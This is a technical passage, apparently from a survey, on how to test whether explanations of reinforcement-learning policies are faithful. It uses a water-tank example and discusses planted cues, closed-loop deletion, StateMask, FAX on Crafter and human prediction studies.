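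Adding a reward for choosing tools only when a task needs them almost eliminated cue-driven choices, and accuracy was at least as good as in training without a cue. Training on the same data with and without this reward could therefore produce two agents that differ mainly in their use of the cue. An explainer that works should rank the cue high for the agent trained without the reward and low for the agent trained with it.

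### Brake lights and coins

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a well-known failure of trained policies in which the environment already contains a misleading cue. A network learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light instead of the road. It may match the recordings better than a network that cannot see the dashboard, yet drive worse. The effect also appeared in other tasks when the previous action was added to the observation, for example by printing it on the screen of an Atari game.

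A cue of this kind is especially useful for testing because the policy's own actions produce it. In a recording, switching off the light in one frame makes the network less likely to brake, so an open-loop test correctly ranks the light first. But if the network is driving and never brakes unless the light is already on, the light never comes on, and hiding it for the whole drive changes nothing.

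*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. An explanation that says such an agent runs right because of the coin is therefore wrong.

The experiment does not establish why the agents run right. They may be responding to the wall at the end of the level, or they may run right by default, in which case no feature on the screen explains their direction. A tester would have to move or remove the wall to find out. Even if an agent's direction does not depend on the coin, its estimate of its return may, so a map of that estimate could correctly highlight the coin.

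Both papers study how policies fail, and neither scores explanation methods. Scoring explanation methods with their agents would require computing saliency maps for many states and counting how often the cue ranks above the true cause.

### Chess pieces marked by experts

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SARFA, also used human labels. Strong chess players marked the pieces that mattered to the best move in a set of puzzles. SARFA's saliency maps for a chess engine agreed with these labels better than earlier methods' maps did.

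Chess puzzles are a favourable case for human labels. A puzzle usually has one winning move, which works because of particular pieces, so a strong player and a strong engine have good reason to depend on the same ones. However, the experts marked the pieces a person needs to notice to see why the move wins. An engine that examines a huge number of positions may also depend on a pawn that blocks a defence no person would consider. A map that correctly highlighted that pawn would score lower because the experts hadn't marked it.

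The score therefore measures agreement with experts, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A tester can check a disputed piece by removing it and rerunning the engine. If the move changes, the engine's original choice depended on that piece, whether or not the experts marked it.

The difference would matter more for Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent, since few people would mark the opponent's paddle as the agent's main cue for where the ball is.

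### Building a valid benchmark

A benchmark with a planted cue can avoid most of these problems if the tester confirms what each agent uses before scoring any explanation:

1. Plant a cue that predicts the best action during training, and train several agents with it. Train control agents in the same environment with the cue set at random.
2. Break the correlation in a separate set of test states, so that the cue and the true cause vary independently. Use the simulator to make the changes wherever possible.
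3. For each agent, change only the cue and record whether the action changes. Then change only the true cause. Keep the states in which the agent depends on one and not the other.
4. Have each explainer rank the inputs in those states, and count how often it ranks the input that the agent uses above the one that it ignores. Compare the result with a random ranking.

In the tank example, the second controller can serve as the planted agent and the original as the control. At the settled level of 0.2, both release 1.1. If we raise the display to 1.4 while the inflow stays at 1, the second controller releases 1.5 and the original still releases 1.1. If we instead raise the inflow and its gauge to 1.4 while the display stays at 1, the second controller still releases 1.1 and the original releases 1.5. A faithful explanation should therefore rank the display above the gauge for the second controller,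 and give the reverse order for the original.

The tester should compare the first action after each change. With the inflow at 1.4 and the display at 1, the second controller lets the level rise from 0.2 to 0.6 in one step, then releases more water because the level is higher. By then, the true cause has affected the controller through the level, so the gauge might appear to matter.

The control agents show whether an explainer is just picking out conspicuous objects. If the cue is a bright square, such an explainer will rank the square first for every agent, which is correct for the planted agents but wrong for the controls, which ignore it. With equal numbers of each, the explainer will be right half the time, no better than guessing.

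Breaking the correlation can also change the explanations. When the display and the gauge always matched, conditional Shapley values gave them 0.25 each for the second controller. If both are still 0.5 or 1.5 but vary independently at each step, a display reading of 1.5 gets 0.5 and the gauge gets 0. The same method now explains the same controller correctly because the reference states differ. A benchmark should therefore specify which states the explainer had access to. Mismatched readings are also unfamiliar to an agent trained on matching ones, so it helps to report scores for ordinary states separately.

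The method used to confirm the cause should differ from the explainers' own methods, so that no explainer has an advantage. Changing the cue to another value from training is usually fairer than blacking it out.

Many trained agents will use both the cue and the true cause, and some will use the cue only in certain states, as the taxi agent used the passenger's description only once it had someone to drop off. The tester can then compare the explainer's scores with how much the agent's actions changed in step 3, instead of requiring one correct order. Because training runs differ, the tester has to repeat the confirmation for every agent, including the controls.

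The taxi and CartPole experiments included most of this procedure. The researchers planted cues, broke the correlations and observed the effects on the agents' returns, but they didn't compare rankings from several explainers. Adding that comparison would take little effort for the taxi, which has so few states that a tester could check the agent's dependence on the destination in every one.

An explainer that finds a planted cue may still fail on ordinary policies. A planted cue is usually strong and confined to one place, which makes it easy to find, whereas a policy trained without one may combine dozens of weak signals. Testers could make the task harder by weakening the cue, but *Spurious Tool Use* suggests that agents may not learn a cue that is right only 70% of the time.

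## Deleting inputs while the policy runs

A policy trained without a planted cue has no known correct explanation to check against, but a tester can still hide one of its inputs while it runs and measure the effect on the return. In closed-loop deletion, the tester starts every run from the same state and replaces the features ranked highest by the explanation, either at every step or only during chosen phases of the task. The deletion curve plots the average return, or the share of runs that succeed, against the number of features replaced. Closed-loop insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of rank.

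### The tank without its readings

Suppose the tank has settled at 0.2, with a measured inflow of 1 and an unmeasured inflow of 0.1. If the controller reads the inflow as zero, it releases only 0.5x, so

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + 0.1 − 0.5x(t) = 0.5x(t) + 1.1

and the level goes 1.2, 1.7, 1.95 and so on towards 2.2. If the controller instead reads the level as zero, it releases 1.0 at every step. The total inflow is 1.1, so the water rises by 0.1 a step without limit.

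| Steps | Both readings | Inflow read as zero | Level read as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.95 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 4.2 |

After one step, losing the inflow reading has raised the water ten times as much as losing the level reading. After 20 steps the two effects are equal, and from then on losing the level reading has the larger effect. The return sums the rewards over the whole run, so the order reverses later when the effects are measured by return. If the reward at each step is minus the distance from the set level, it reverses after 38 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the inflow reading stays more important however long the run lasts.

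A closed-loop ranking therefore needs a stated horizon and discount factor. Over a long undiscounted run, the tank's closed-loop ranking is the reverse of the one from its open-loop deletion curves, where the inflow ranks first.

The level reading matters so much in the long run because the controller has no other way to detect its own errors. When the inflow reading is missing, the water rises until 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 and the outflow again equals the inflow. The controller's action is then the same as before the deletion, but the water is 2 higher. A tester who compared only the actions late in the run would find no effect.

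The replacement value matters here too. If the tester replaces the level reading with its mean, 0.2, the controller keeps releasing 1.1 and the water level stays the same. Losing the reading has a visible effect only when something changes. If the unmeasured inflow rises to 0.15, the level settles at 0.3 under the intact controller but rises by 0.05 a step under the one with the fixed reading. A test with mean replacement therefore has to include the disturbances that the controller uses the reading to correct.

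### Thirty robot tasks

Kim and Park ran closed-loop deletion on OpenVLA-OFT, a network that controls a robot arm. The network takes four kinds of input: images from a scene camera, images from a wrist camera, readings of the arm's position, and a written instruction. They used 30 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

For each task, Kim and Park recorded one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at points where the arm's actions changed sharply. The network plans eight actions at a time, so they moved each boundary to the nearest moment when it plans again. Each block is one kind of input in one phase, such as the wrist camera in the second phase, which gives 12 to 24 blocks per task.

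To delete a block, they replaced the camera picture with an average image, the position with an average reading, or the instruction with an empty one. They scored each set of blocks by the probability that the robot completes the task with only those blocks intact. They estimated each block's Shapley value from 128 random orders, restoring the blocks one at a time and re-running the whole task after each.

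Nobody knows the true values for the robot, so the researchers checked the estimates on a small game with random events, where they could compute every subset's payoff. They used three versions of the game, one with independent effects, one with effects that depended on each other across time, and one with explicit interactions. With 128 sampled orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89 in all three. This is good evidence that the sampling works, but it doesn't test whether an average image is a sensible substitute for a missing camera.

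In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases. In the tasks that differ in their goal, the instruction contributed most early on, and the wrist camera and position readings contributed more later. An explanation that gives each input one number for the whole run would hide this change.

#### Deletion and insertion scores

Kim and Park then deleted the top one to five blocks and re-ran each task. Their deletion score measures the loss of success, so here a high score is good. The insertion score measures how much success returns when only the top blocks are intact. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

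| Ranking of blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

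Leave-one-out deletes a single block, re-runs the task and records the fall in success. Only the ranking by immediate change in action is open-loop. It did far better than random, but was clearly worse than the full method on both scores.

The three rankings made by re-running the task had similar deletion scores. Kim and Park found no clear difference on deletion between their full method and either of the other two, and its lead over the within-phase version on insertion was also unclear. Most of the gain on deletion therefore seems to come from re-running the task, and little from averaging over combinations.

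The comparison also favours these three rankings because the method and the metric both use task success and the same average replacements. The first point of the deletion curve, where only the top block is deleted, repeats the measurement that leave-one-out uses to rank the blocks. A stricter test would rank the blocks with one kind of replacement and score the ranking with another.

Kim and Park did not report such a test, but they recomputed the Shapley values with grey images, blurred images and noise as replacements. Rankings from any two kinds of replacement correlated at 0.734 to 0.816, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. This agreement is much better than in the Pac-Man experiments, where changing the replacement reversed the order of the explainers, and it suggests that the result would hold under the stricter test.

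The insertion scores are low for every ranking because the tester restores at most five of the 12 to 24 blocks, and the robot nearly always fails without the rest. Kim and Park use these scores only to compare rankings. In a task where each phase depends on the one before, insertion may be uninformative until most of the blocks are restored.

#### Inputs that make up for earlier losses

How much an input matters can depend on what went wrong earlier. Suppose the tank's controller loses the inflow reading for three steps, which lets the water reach 1.95, and then gets that reading back. Over the next three steps, the controller brings the water down to 0.42 if it has the level reading, but the water rises to 2.25 if it doesn't. Deleting the level reading therefore leaves the water 1.83 higher. If nothing had gone wrong earlier, deleting it would have left the water only 0.3 higher, at 0.5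 instead of 0.2.

Kim and Park looked for the same effect between an earlier block i and a later block j. They measured

V(S ∪ {i, j}) − V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {j}) + V(S)

where V is the rate of success and S is a random set of other blocks that stay intact. A negative average means that either block can partly stand in for the other. They found 1,046 pairs with a negative average. In these pairs, the later block added 0.025 to the rate of success when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when it was missing, a ratio of about 3.3.

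This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs were chosen for their negative values. A negative value means, by definition, that the later block adds more when the earlier one is missing, so these pairs were bound to show a rise. A second round of measurements with fresh sets S provides better evidence. The average was −0.066 for 38 pairs picked as strongly negative, +0.182 for 52 picked as strongly positive, and +0.006 for 60 control pairs that had started near zero.

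They also distinguished two kinds of recovery after the loss of an early block. In behavioural recovery, the later block helps to bring the arm back towards its original path. In functional recovery, the later block rescues the task itself, and does so by more than it would have contributed if nothing had been lost. These are the shares of pairs that showed each, averaged over tasks:

| | Positive pairs | Negative pairs | Controls |
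|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural recovery | 20.0% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Functional recovery | 6.0% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Both | 2.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

Behavioural recovery was most common among the controls, so a return to the usual path is poor evidence that a later input made up for the loss. Among the negative pairs, 62.5% showed functional recovery alone, meaning the later input helped save the task without returning the arm to its usual path. The 81.3% does not independently confirm the negative interactions because, as Kim and Park point out, the criterion for functional recovery is the same quantity with its sign reversed, measured with all the other blocks intact.

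#### One policy and one good run per task

Kim and Park tested one policy in one simulator. They took the phases of each task from one successful run and kept the phase boundaries at the same times in every later run. If hiding the wrist camera delays the grasp, the arm may still be grasping when the scheduled lifting phase begins. A tester who hides an input "during lifting" would then hide it during the grasp.

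Choosing situations in which the policy succeeds also makes harmful inputs hard to find, because removing one can hardly make the policy succeed more often. Kim and Park leave failed runs, other policies and real robots to future work.

### Ranking moments instead of inputs

Some explanations rank the moments of a run by how much they mattered to the result. Saulières describes methods that pick out the most important time steps, states or actions. To delete a moment, the tester replaces the action taken there without masking the policy's inputs. A strange action may still lead the policy into an unfamiliar state.

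#### Random actions at the critical steps

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to recorded games, and use it to predict the final reward and find the steps that mattered to it. They also designed a test for such explanations, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, describe in detail:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded run and take the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%.
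2. Find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this stretch, then take random actions until it ends.
4. Let the policy finish the run, and record the change in reward, d.

The score is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the run. A high score is good, although EDGE originally used the opposite sign. If 20 random actions in a 200-step game change the result completely, the score is log(1) − log(0.1) = 2.3, in natural logarithms.

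Because the second term raises the score for short stretches, a random ranking can beat the perfect result above. A random ranking scatters its top steps, so its longest stretch in the same game might be only two steps. If the game involves chance, and the average change is 20% of the maximum even when the random actions have no effect, the random ranking scores log(0.2) − log(0.01) = 3.0. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with three others, none of which was a random ranking.

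The same group changed the test a year later. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) slide a fixed-width window along the run and randomise the actions in the window with the highest average importance. If every explainer gets the same width, the second term is the same for all of them and the problem disappears.

StateMask uses a second network that selects, at each step, either the policy's action or a random one. This network learns to keep the return close to the original, and the steps at which it lets the policy act count as important. Over ten games, the return with these random actions differed from the original by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at worst. However, a network that never chose a random action would show no difference. Training can include a bonus for randomising more steps, but Cheng and colleagues set this bonus to zero in five of the ten games, so judging the differences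 in those games requires knowing how many steps were random.

StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten games. Another experiment gives numbers that are easier to read. Cheng and colleagues attacked the agent at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest, and recorded the change in its winning rate, in percentage points:

| Game | EDGE | Highest value | Largest Q-value gap | StateMask |
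|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

The third column ranks states by their value V, and the fourth ranks them by the gap between the best and average Q-values. These two measures can differ. For the road-sign vehicle, the values at the two junctions are similar, 8 at the first and 9 at the second, but the gap is 0 at the first and 5 at the second.

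StateMask's lead is clear in Pong but small in Connect 4 and StarCraft II, where the results also varied by several points between repeats. As with the robot, the winning method learned from the kind of intervention the test applies. Cheng and colleagues also mention that StateMask can miss steps with opposite effects. If a run contains a brilliant move and a blunder, randomising both may leave the return unchanged, so both can look unimportant.

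RICE uses the ranking to improve the agent by resuming its training from the most critical states. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of improvement as a separate way to evaluate explanations. In a driving task, the agent's score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with RICE's states and to 11.7 with randomly chosen ones. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the corresponding scores were 3,664 and 3,649, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues note that an agent may already act perfectly in a critical state, in which case more training there helps little. A faithful ranking could therefore fail to improve the agent.

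#### Default actions in the unimportant states

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) replaces the policy's action with a simple default, usually repeating the previous action. Its ranking method comes from software testing, where engineers look for bugs by comparing which lines of code ran in passing and failing tests.

In each of many runs, they switch a random selection of states to the default action. A run passes if it earns more than a chosen reward. For each state, let F be the share of failing runs in which the default replaced the policy there, and let P be the same share of passing runs. One of their four formulas, called Tarantula, gives the state a score of

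F / (F + P)

Suppose 50 runs that visited a state failed and 50 passed, and the default acted there in 40 of the failing runs and 10 of the passing ones. The score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, whereas a state in which the default makes no difference scores 0.5. Ochiai, another of the formulas, divides the 40 by the square root of 50 × 50, the number of failing runs times the number of runs with the default, and also gives 0.8. Wong-II subtracts 10 from 40, and Zoltar adds a heavy penalty for exceptions to the pattern. (The definitions printed in the paper have the policy and the default the other way round. That would rank the most important states last, so it is presumably a slip.)

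To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues let the policy act only in the top-ranked states and use the default everywhere else. This is an insertion test on states. They add states until the agent recovers 90% of its original reward. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

| Environment | States needed, ranked | States needed, random | Steps under the policy, ranked | Steps under the policy, random |
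|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| Space Invaders | 30 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Battle Zone | 30 | 86 | 84 | 84 |
| Phoenix | 30 | 92 | 97 | 92 |

In CartPole and Pong, the ranking clearly worked. In Space Invaders, the policy was needed in only 30% of the states, but the agent spent so much time in them that the policy still chose 93% of the actions. The policy chose at least 84% of the actions in 13 of the 17 Atari games where the agent reached 90% of its reward. In Battle Zone and Phoenix, the ranking did no better than a random one by this measure. In six more games, the agent never reached 90%, partly because the ranking left out many of the states that the agent later met.

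The published scores also take the best of the four formulas at each point of the curve, an advantage that the random ranking lacks.

*Causal policy ranking (2021)* notes that these formulas measure correlation, and ranks decisions by their counterfactual effects instead. The objection is weaker here than in software testing, where the lines that run are not chosen at random. Pouget and colleagues randomly choose where the default takes over, so an association with failure should mostly reflect a causal effect.

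The choice of default action affects the result, as the choice of replacement value does. In the settled tank, no decision matters if the default is to repeat the previous action, which releases another 1.1, but every decision would matter if the default were to release nothing. Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with random actions as the default and got similar or slightly worse results, differing by at most 10% in most games.

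Their rankings may also reflect the task more than the policy. In CartPole, a good policy and a bad one chose the same action in 80% of the states ranked in the top tenth. The researchers suggest that policies learn the most important decisions first and so differ mainly in the less important ones.

### Reliance, recovery and tolerance

When hiding an input lowers the return, the size of the drop depends on how much the policy relies on that input, how well the policy recovers from errors, and how much error the environment tolerates, so a single score combines all three.

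Suppose the tank overflows at 2 above the set level, and compare it with a tank that has a higher rim and with a controller that uses u = 1.0x + 1.0d. All three cases put the same weight on the inflow reading:

| Case | Settled level, both readings | Settled level, inflow read as zero | Overflows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, rim at 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | Yes, at step 4 |
| Original controller, rim at 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | No |
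| u = 1.0x + 1.0d, rim at 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No |

If a test recorded only whether the tank overflowed, the inflow reading would appear essential in the first case and irrelevant in the others. The higher rim allows larger errors, and the stronger response to the level helps the controller recover from them. Conversely, if almost any error ruins the task, deleting a feature that the policy uses only slightly can make that feature appear essential.

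A tester can separate the policy's reliance on an input from other effects with one extra query per step. At each step of the run with the hidden input, the tester also gives the policy the true input and records the action it chooses, but doesn't carry that action out. For the inflow reading, the two actions differ by 1.0 at every step in all three cases. For the level reading of the original controller, they differ by 0.1 at first and 1.1 after 20 steps, and the difference grows because the water level drifts. Reporting the water level as well as any overflow shows how much of the result is due to the rim.

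In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for agents that keep learning after a change. They specify which part of the interaction changed, such as the observations, the dynamics or the reward, and report the immediate damage separately from the recovery. They would class a hidden input as a change in the observations, which none of the studies they selected had tested. A frozen policy cannot learn to adapt, but its immediate damage and later recovery are still worth reporting separately.

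Deleting the lowest-ranked features is also a useful test. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the dual of the usual test, because performance should hardly change. If performance collapses, the ranking may be wrong, the environment may be intolerant of small errors, or the replacement values may be confusing the policy. Such confusion is as much of a risk here as on recorded states, and in a closed loop it can recur at every step. Kim and Park acknowledge that the size of their credits may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs, so they rely on the order of the blocks.

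### The cost of re-running the task

Kim and Park's method needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for a task with 20 blocks, while an exact calculation would have to cover more than a million subsets. The 30 tasks together need 77,568 runs for one kind of replacement and about 310,000 for all four, not counting runs to measure interactions or recovery. A single run can last 300 steps and require 38 queries of a large network. Huber and colleagues' open-loop test on an Atari game took 84,000 queries in total.

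Leave-one-out has only 21 conditions for such a task, although each needs several runs because the results vary. A tester could also shortlist the blocks whose deletion immediately changes the action most, and re-run the task only for those. This would take far fewer runs but risk missing inputs like the tank's level reading, whose deletion changes the action by only 0.1 at first.

StateMask uses its computation to train the second network, which took 800 steps for CartPole and 80 million for StarCraft II. RICE simplifies the training objective and reduces training time by 16.8% on average, with similar fidelity scores.

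Cutting off a real car's sensors or making it steer at random to test an explanation would be unsafe, so these methods need a simulator. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical agents usually have one already because they need it for training. Replaying a run's recorded actions returns the simulator to a chosen moment only if any random events also repeat. The simulator must also match the real system's tolerance for error. If the simulated tank had its rim at 3 and the real one had it at 2, deleting the inflow reading would cause no overflow in the simulation, but the real tank would overflow at the fourth step.

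## Predicting the policy's actions from its explanation

Deletion tests need a ranking of inputs or moments to delete, but many explanations are sentences, such as "the agent is collecting wood to build a table". Simulation accuracy can be measured for these too. A person or a language model reads the explanation and predicts what the policy will do in an unseen state. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's real actions.

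An evaluator given the original tank controller's formula will correctly predict an outflow of 1.15 when the level is 0.3 and the inflow is 1, but that prediction would be wrong for the altered controller.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations on precision and generality. An explanation is precise if the predictions people draw from it are correct, and general if it lets them make predictions about unseen inputs. A perfectly precise explanation can still be nearly useless if it supports only one safe prediction.

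### CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to policies for the Minecraft-like game Crafter. They trained three deep Q-networks with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Each policy observes the nearby map, its inventory, its vital statistics and a few other facts. The benchmark lists all these observations as 104 named features.

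The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question, such as "When will the model sleep?" An explanation system answers the question with the help of four tools:

- SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value.
- HIGHLIGHTS uses the Q-values to pick out the five most important steps of the episode.
- MACE searches for a similar state in which the policy acts differently.
- State Editing changes chosen features and returns the policy's new action.

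The evaluator, a language model called Qwen3-32B, reads the state, the question and the answer, then writes five tests. Each test consists of a claim from the answer, an edit to the state, and the action that the policy should take after the edit if the claim is true. The benchmark then runs the policy on the edited state and counts the test as correct if the policy takes the predicted action.

### FAX and its scores

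Kim and colleagues also propose FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI), in which a language model checks its own draft explanation against the policy. After calling the tools and writing a draft, it does the following:

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
2. Note the evidence for each claim, and flag claims that rest only on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or general knowledge of the game.
3. Plan up to three tests of each flagged claim, using State Editing or MACE, and state which result would contradict it.
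4. Run the tests and mark each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. Write the final answer, removing or correcting refuted claims and omitting or hedging inconclusive ones.

For example, if the draft claims that the agent is making a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the observed state and test whether the action changes.

The table gives the simulation accuracy for each kind of question, averaged over three runs:

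| Method | Counterfactual | What if | Plan | Why | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerDashboard (tool outputs only) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Agent that uses tools freely | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| FAX without verification | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| FAX with general reflection instead | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
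| FAX | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The language model without tools had the lowest accuracy, but a language-model judge scored its answers 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, so high scores on these two measures did not indicate accuracy.

The fifth row rules out the possibility that FAX does better simply because it gets a second chance to write the answer. The version in that row started from the same drafts as FAX and reconsidered them without running any tests. When Kim and colleagues scored the versions together, FAX led by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. FAX also came first with a smaller evaluator, Qwen3-8B, although its score fell to 0.28. FAX used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the version without verification.

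It is less clear how much of FAX's lead reflects better understanding of the policy. FAX observes what the policy does after particular edits and can include the results in its answer, which the evaluator can then turn into tests. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave tests that copied an edit from the explanation only 0.3 of the normal weight, but they describe no such reduction for Crafter. They acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with an agent that makes as many extra queries but does not aim them at specific claims.

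The tests also differ between explanations, so a system that makes simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states. A fixed set would also let the evaluator make predictions without an explanation, which is impossible in the present design because the evaluator derives its tests from the explanation.

### Faithful by construction

FAX uses only State Editing and MACE for verification because Kim and colleagues regard the results of these methods as "inherently faithful", meaning that running the policy directly settles whether a result is true. The statement "in edited state s′, the policy chooses action a" is true exactly when π(s′) = a. MACE accepts a counterfactual only after the policy has chosen a different action in the proposed state.

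SHAP also runs the policy on altered inputs, but it combines many outputs into one number that depends on the background data and the sampling, so no single run can show that a SHAP score of 0.76 is correct. HIGHLIGHTS also infers importance, in its case from Q-values. Kim and colleagues therefore use SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS only to suggest claims, not to confirm them.

This guarantee covers the result of an edit, but not inferences drawn from that result. In the settled tank, setting the level reading to zero lowers the outflow from 1.1 to 1.0 for both the original and the altered controller. Someone might conclude that both release more water whenever the level rises, which is false for the altered controller near 0.2.

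Redundant inputs can lead FAX to the opposite error. The road-sign vehicle's Agent B can use the distance as well as the direction, so hiding only the direction leaves its action unchanged, and FAX counts such a result as refuting the claim that the direction matters. FAX is allowed three tests per claim, so it could correct this error by hiding both inputs, but only if the language model proposes that test.

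State Editing in this benchmark also changes the policy's observation rather than the game, so the edited state may be one that can't occur in the game. The policy's response to such a state is still part of its behavior, but may be irrelevant to how it actually plays.

### Objective tests with people

Kim and colleagues did not test whether people make better predictions with FAX. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding record only their opinions. For debugging an agent, they propose four prediction tasks:

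| Task | What people have to identify | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | The agent's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term behaviour |
| Goal | The goal the agent was trained to pursue | Needs a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What the agent is trying to do over the next few steps | Has no agreed definition |
| Counterfactual | A change to the state that would change the action | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |

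They would also record how long people take, although this is a noisy measure. For people working alongside agents, they suggest measuring the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. A team can score well without any explanation, so they recommend including a condition without explanations.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four Ms Pac-Man agents: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose lives as fast as possible. Participants chose among these four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

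They were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent acting in a similar situation, and 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps. Their accuracy was 28.7% with a sentence describing the next action and 22.5% with a SARFA saliency map. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose lives, the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecast was close to chance.

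SARFA's maps may be faithful despite this result, because a map can correctly show which pixels affected one action without revealing the agent's goal. The video's success is also weak evidence about explanations, since a video shows more of the agent's behaviour without giving reasons for it.

The participants' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. When they were very confident after reading a description of the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Their ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was did not correlate with accuracy either.

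Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result for next-action prediction in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They fitted a decision tree to an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task and used a language model to turn the tree's path for the current state into an explanation. Twenty-nine people predicted the agent's next move before and after reading explanations. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and did not differ significantly from the odds with explanations written by a human expert.

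The odds were about 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model based on samples of the agent's states and actions. The sample-based explanations therefore seem to have been worse than no explanation. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds and could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements.

### Correct predictions for the wrong reasons

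An evaluator can predict well without learning anything from the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on inputs that the classifiers had labeled correctly half the time. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names. Always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5, so the language models must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes.

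Hiding the class names let explanations score well by revealing them. An explanation that only named the predicted class scored higher than all the real explanations. A policy's explanation could similarly raise its score by stating the action that the evaluator has to predict.

#### Baselines

The simplest control is to ask for the same predictions without the explanation and measure the gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

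(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a policy moves right in 80% of the test states, an evaluator who always guesses "right" scores 0.80. If the explanation raises the score to 0.85, the normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which means the evaluator makes a quarter fewer errors. When a policy chooses its actions at random, even a perfect explanation cannot raise the gain to 1. For example, if the action probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, an evaluator can expect to be right at most 34% of the time.

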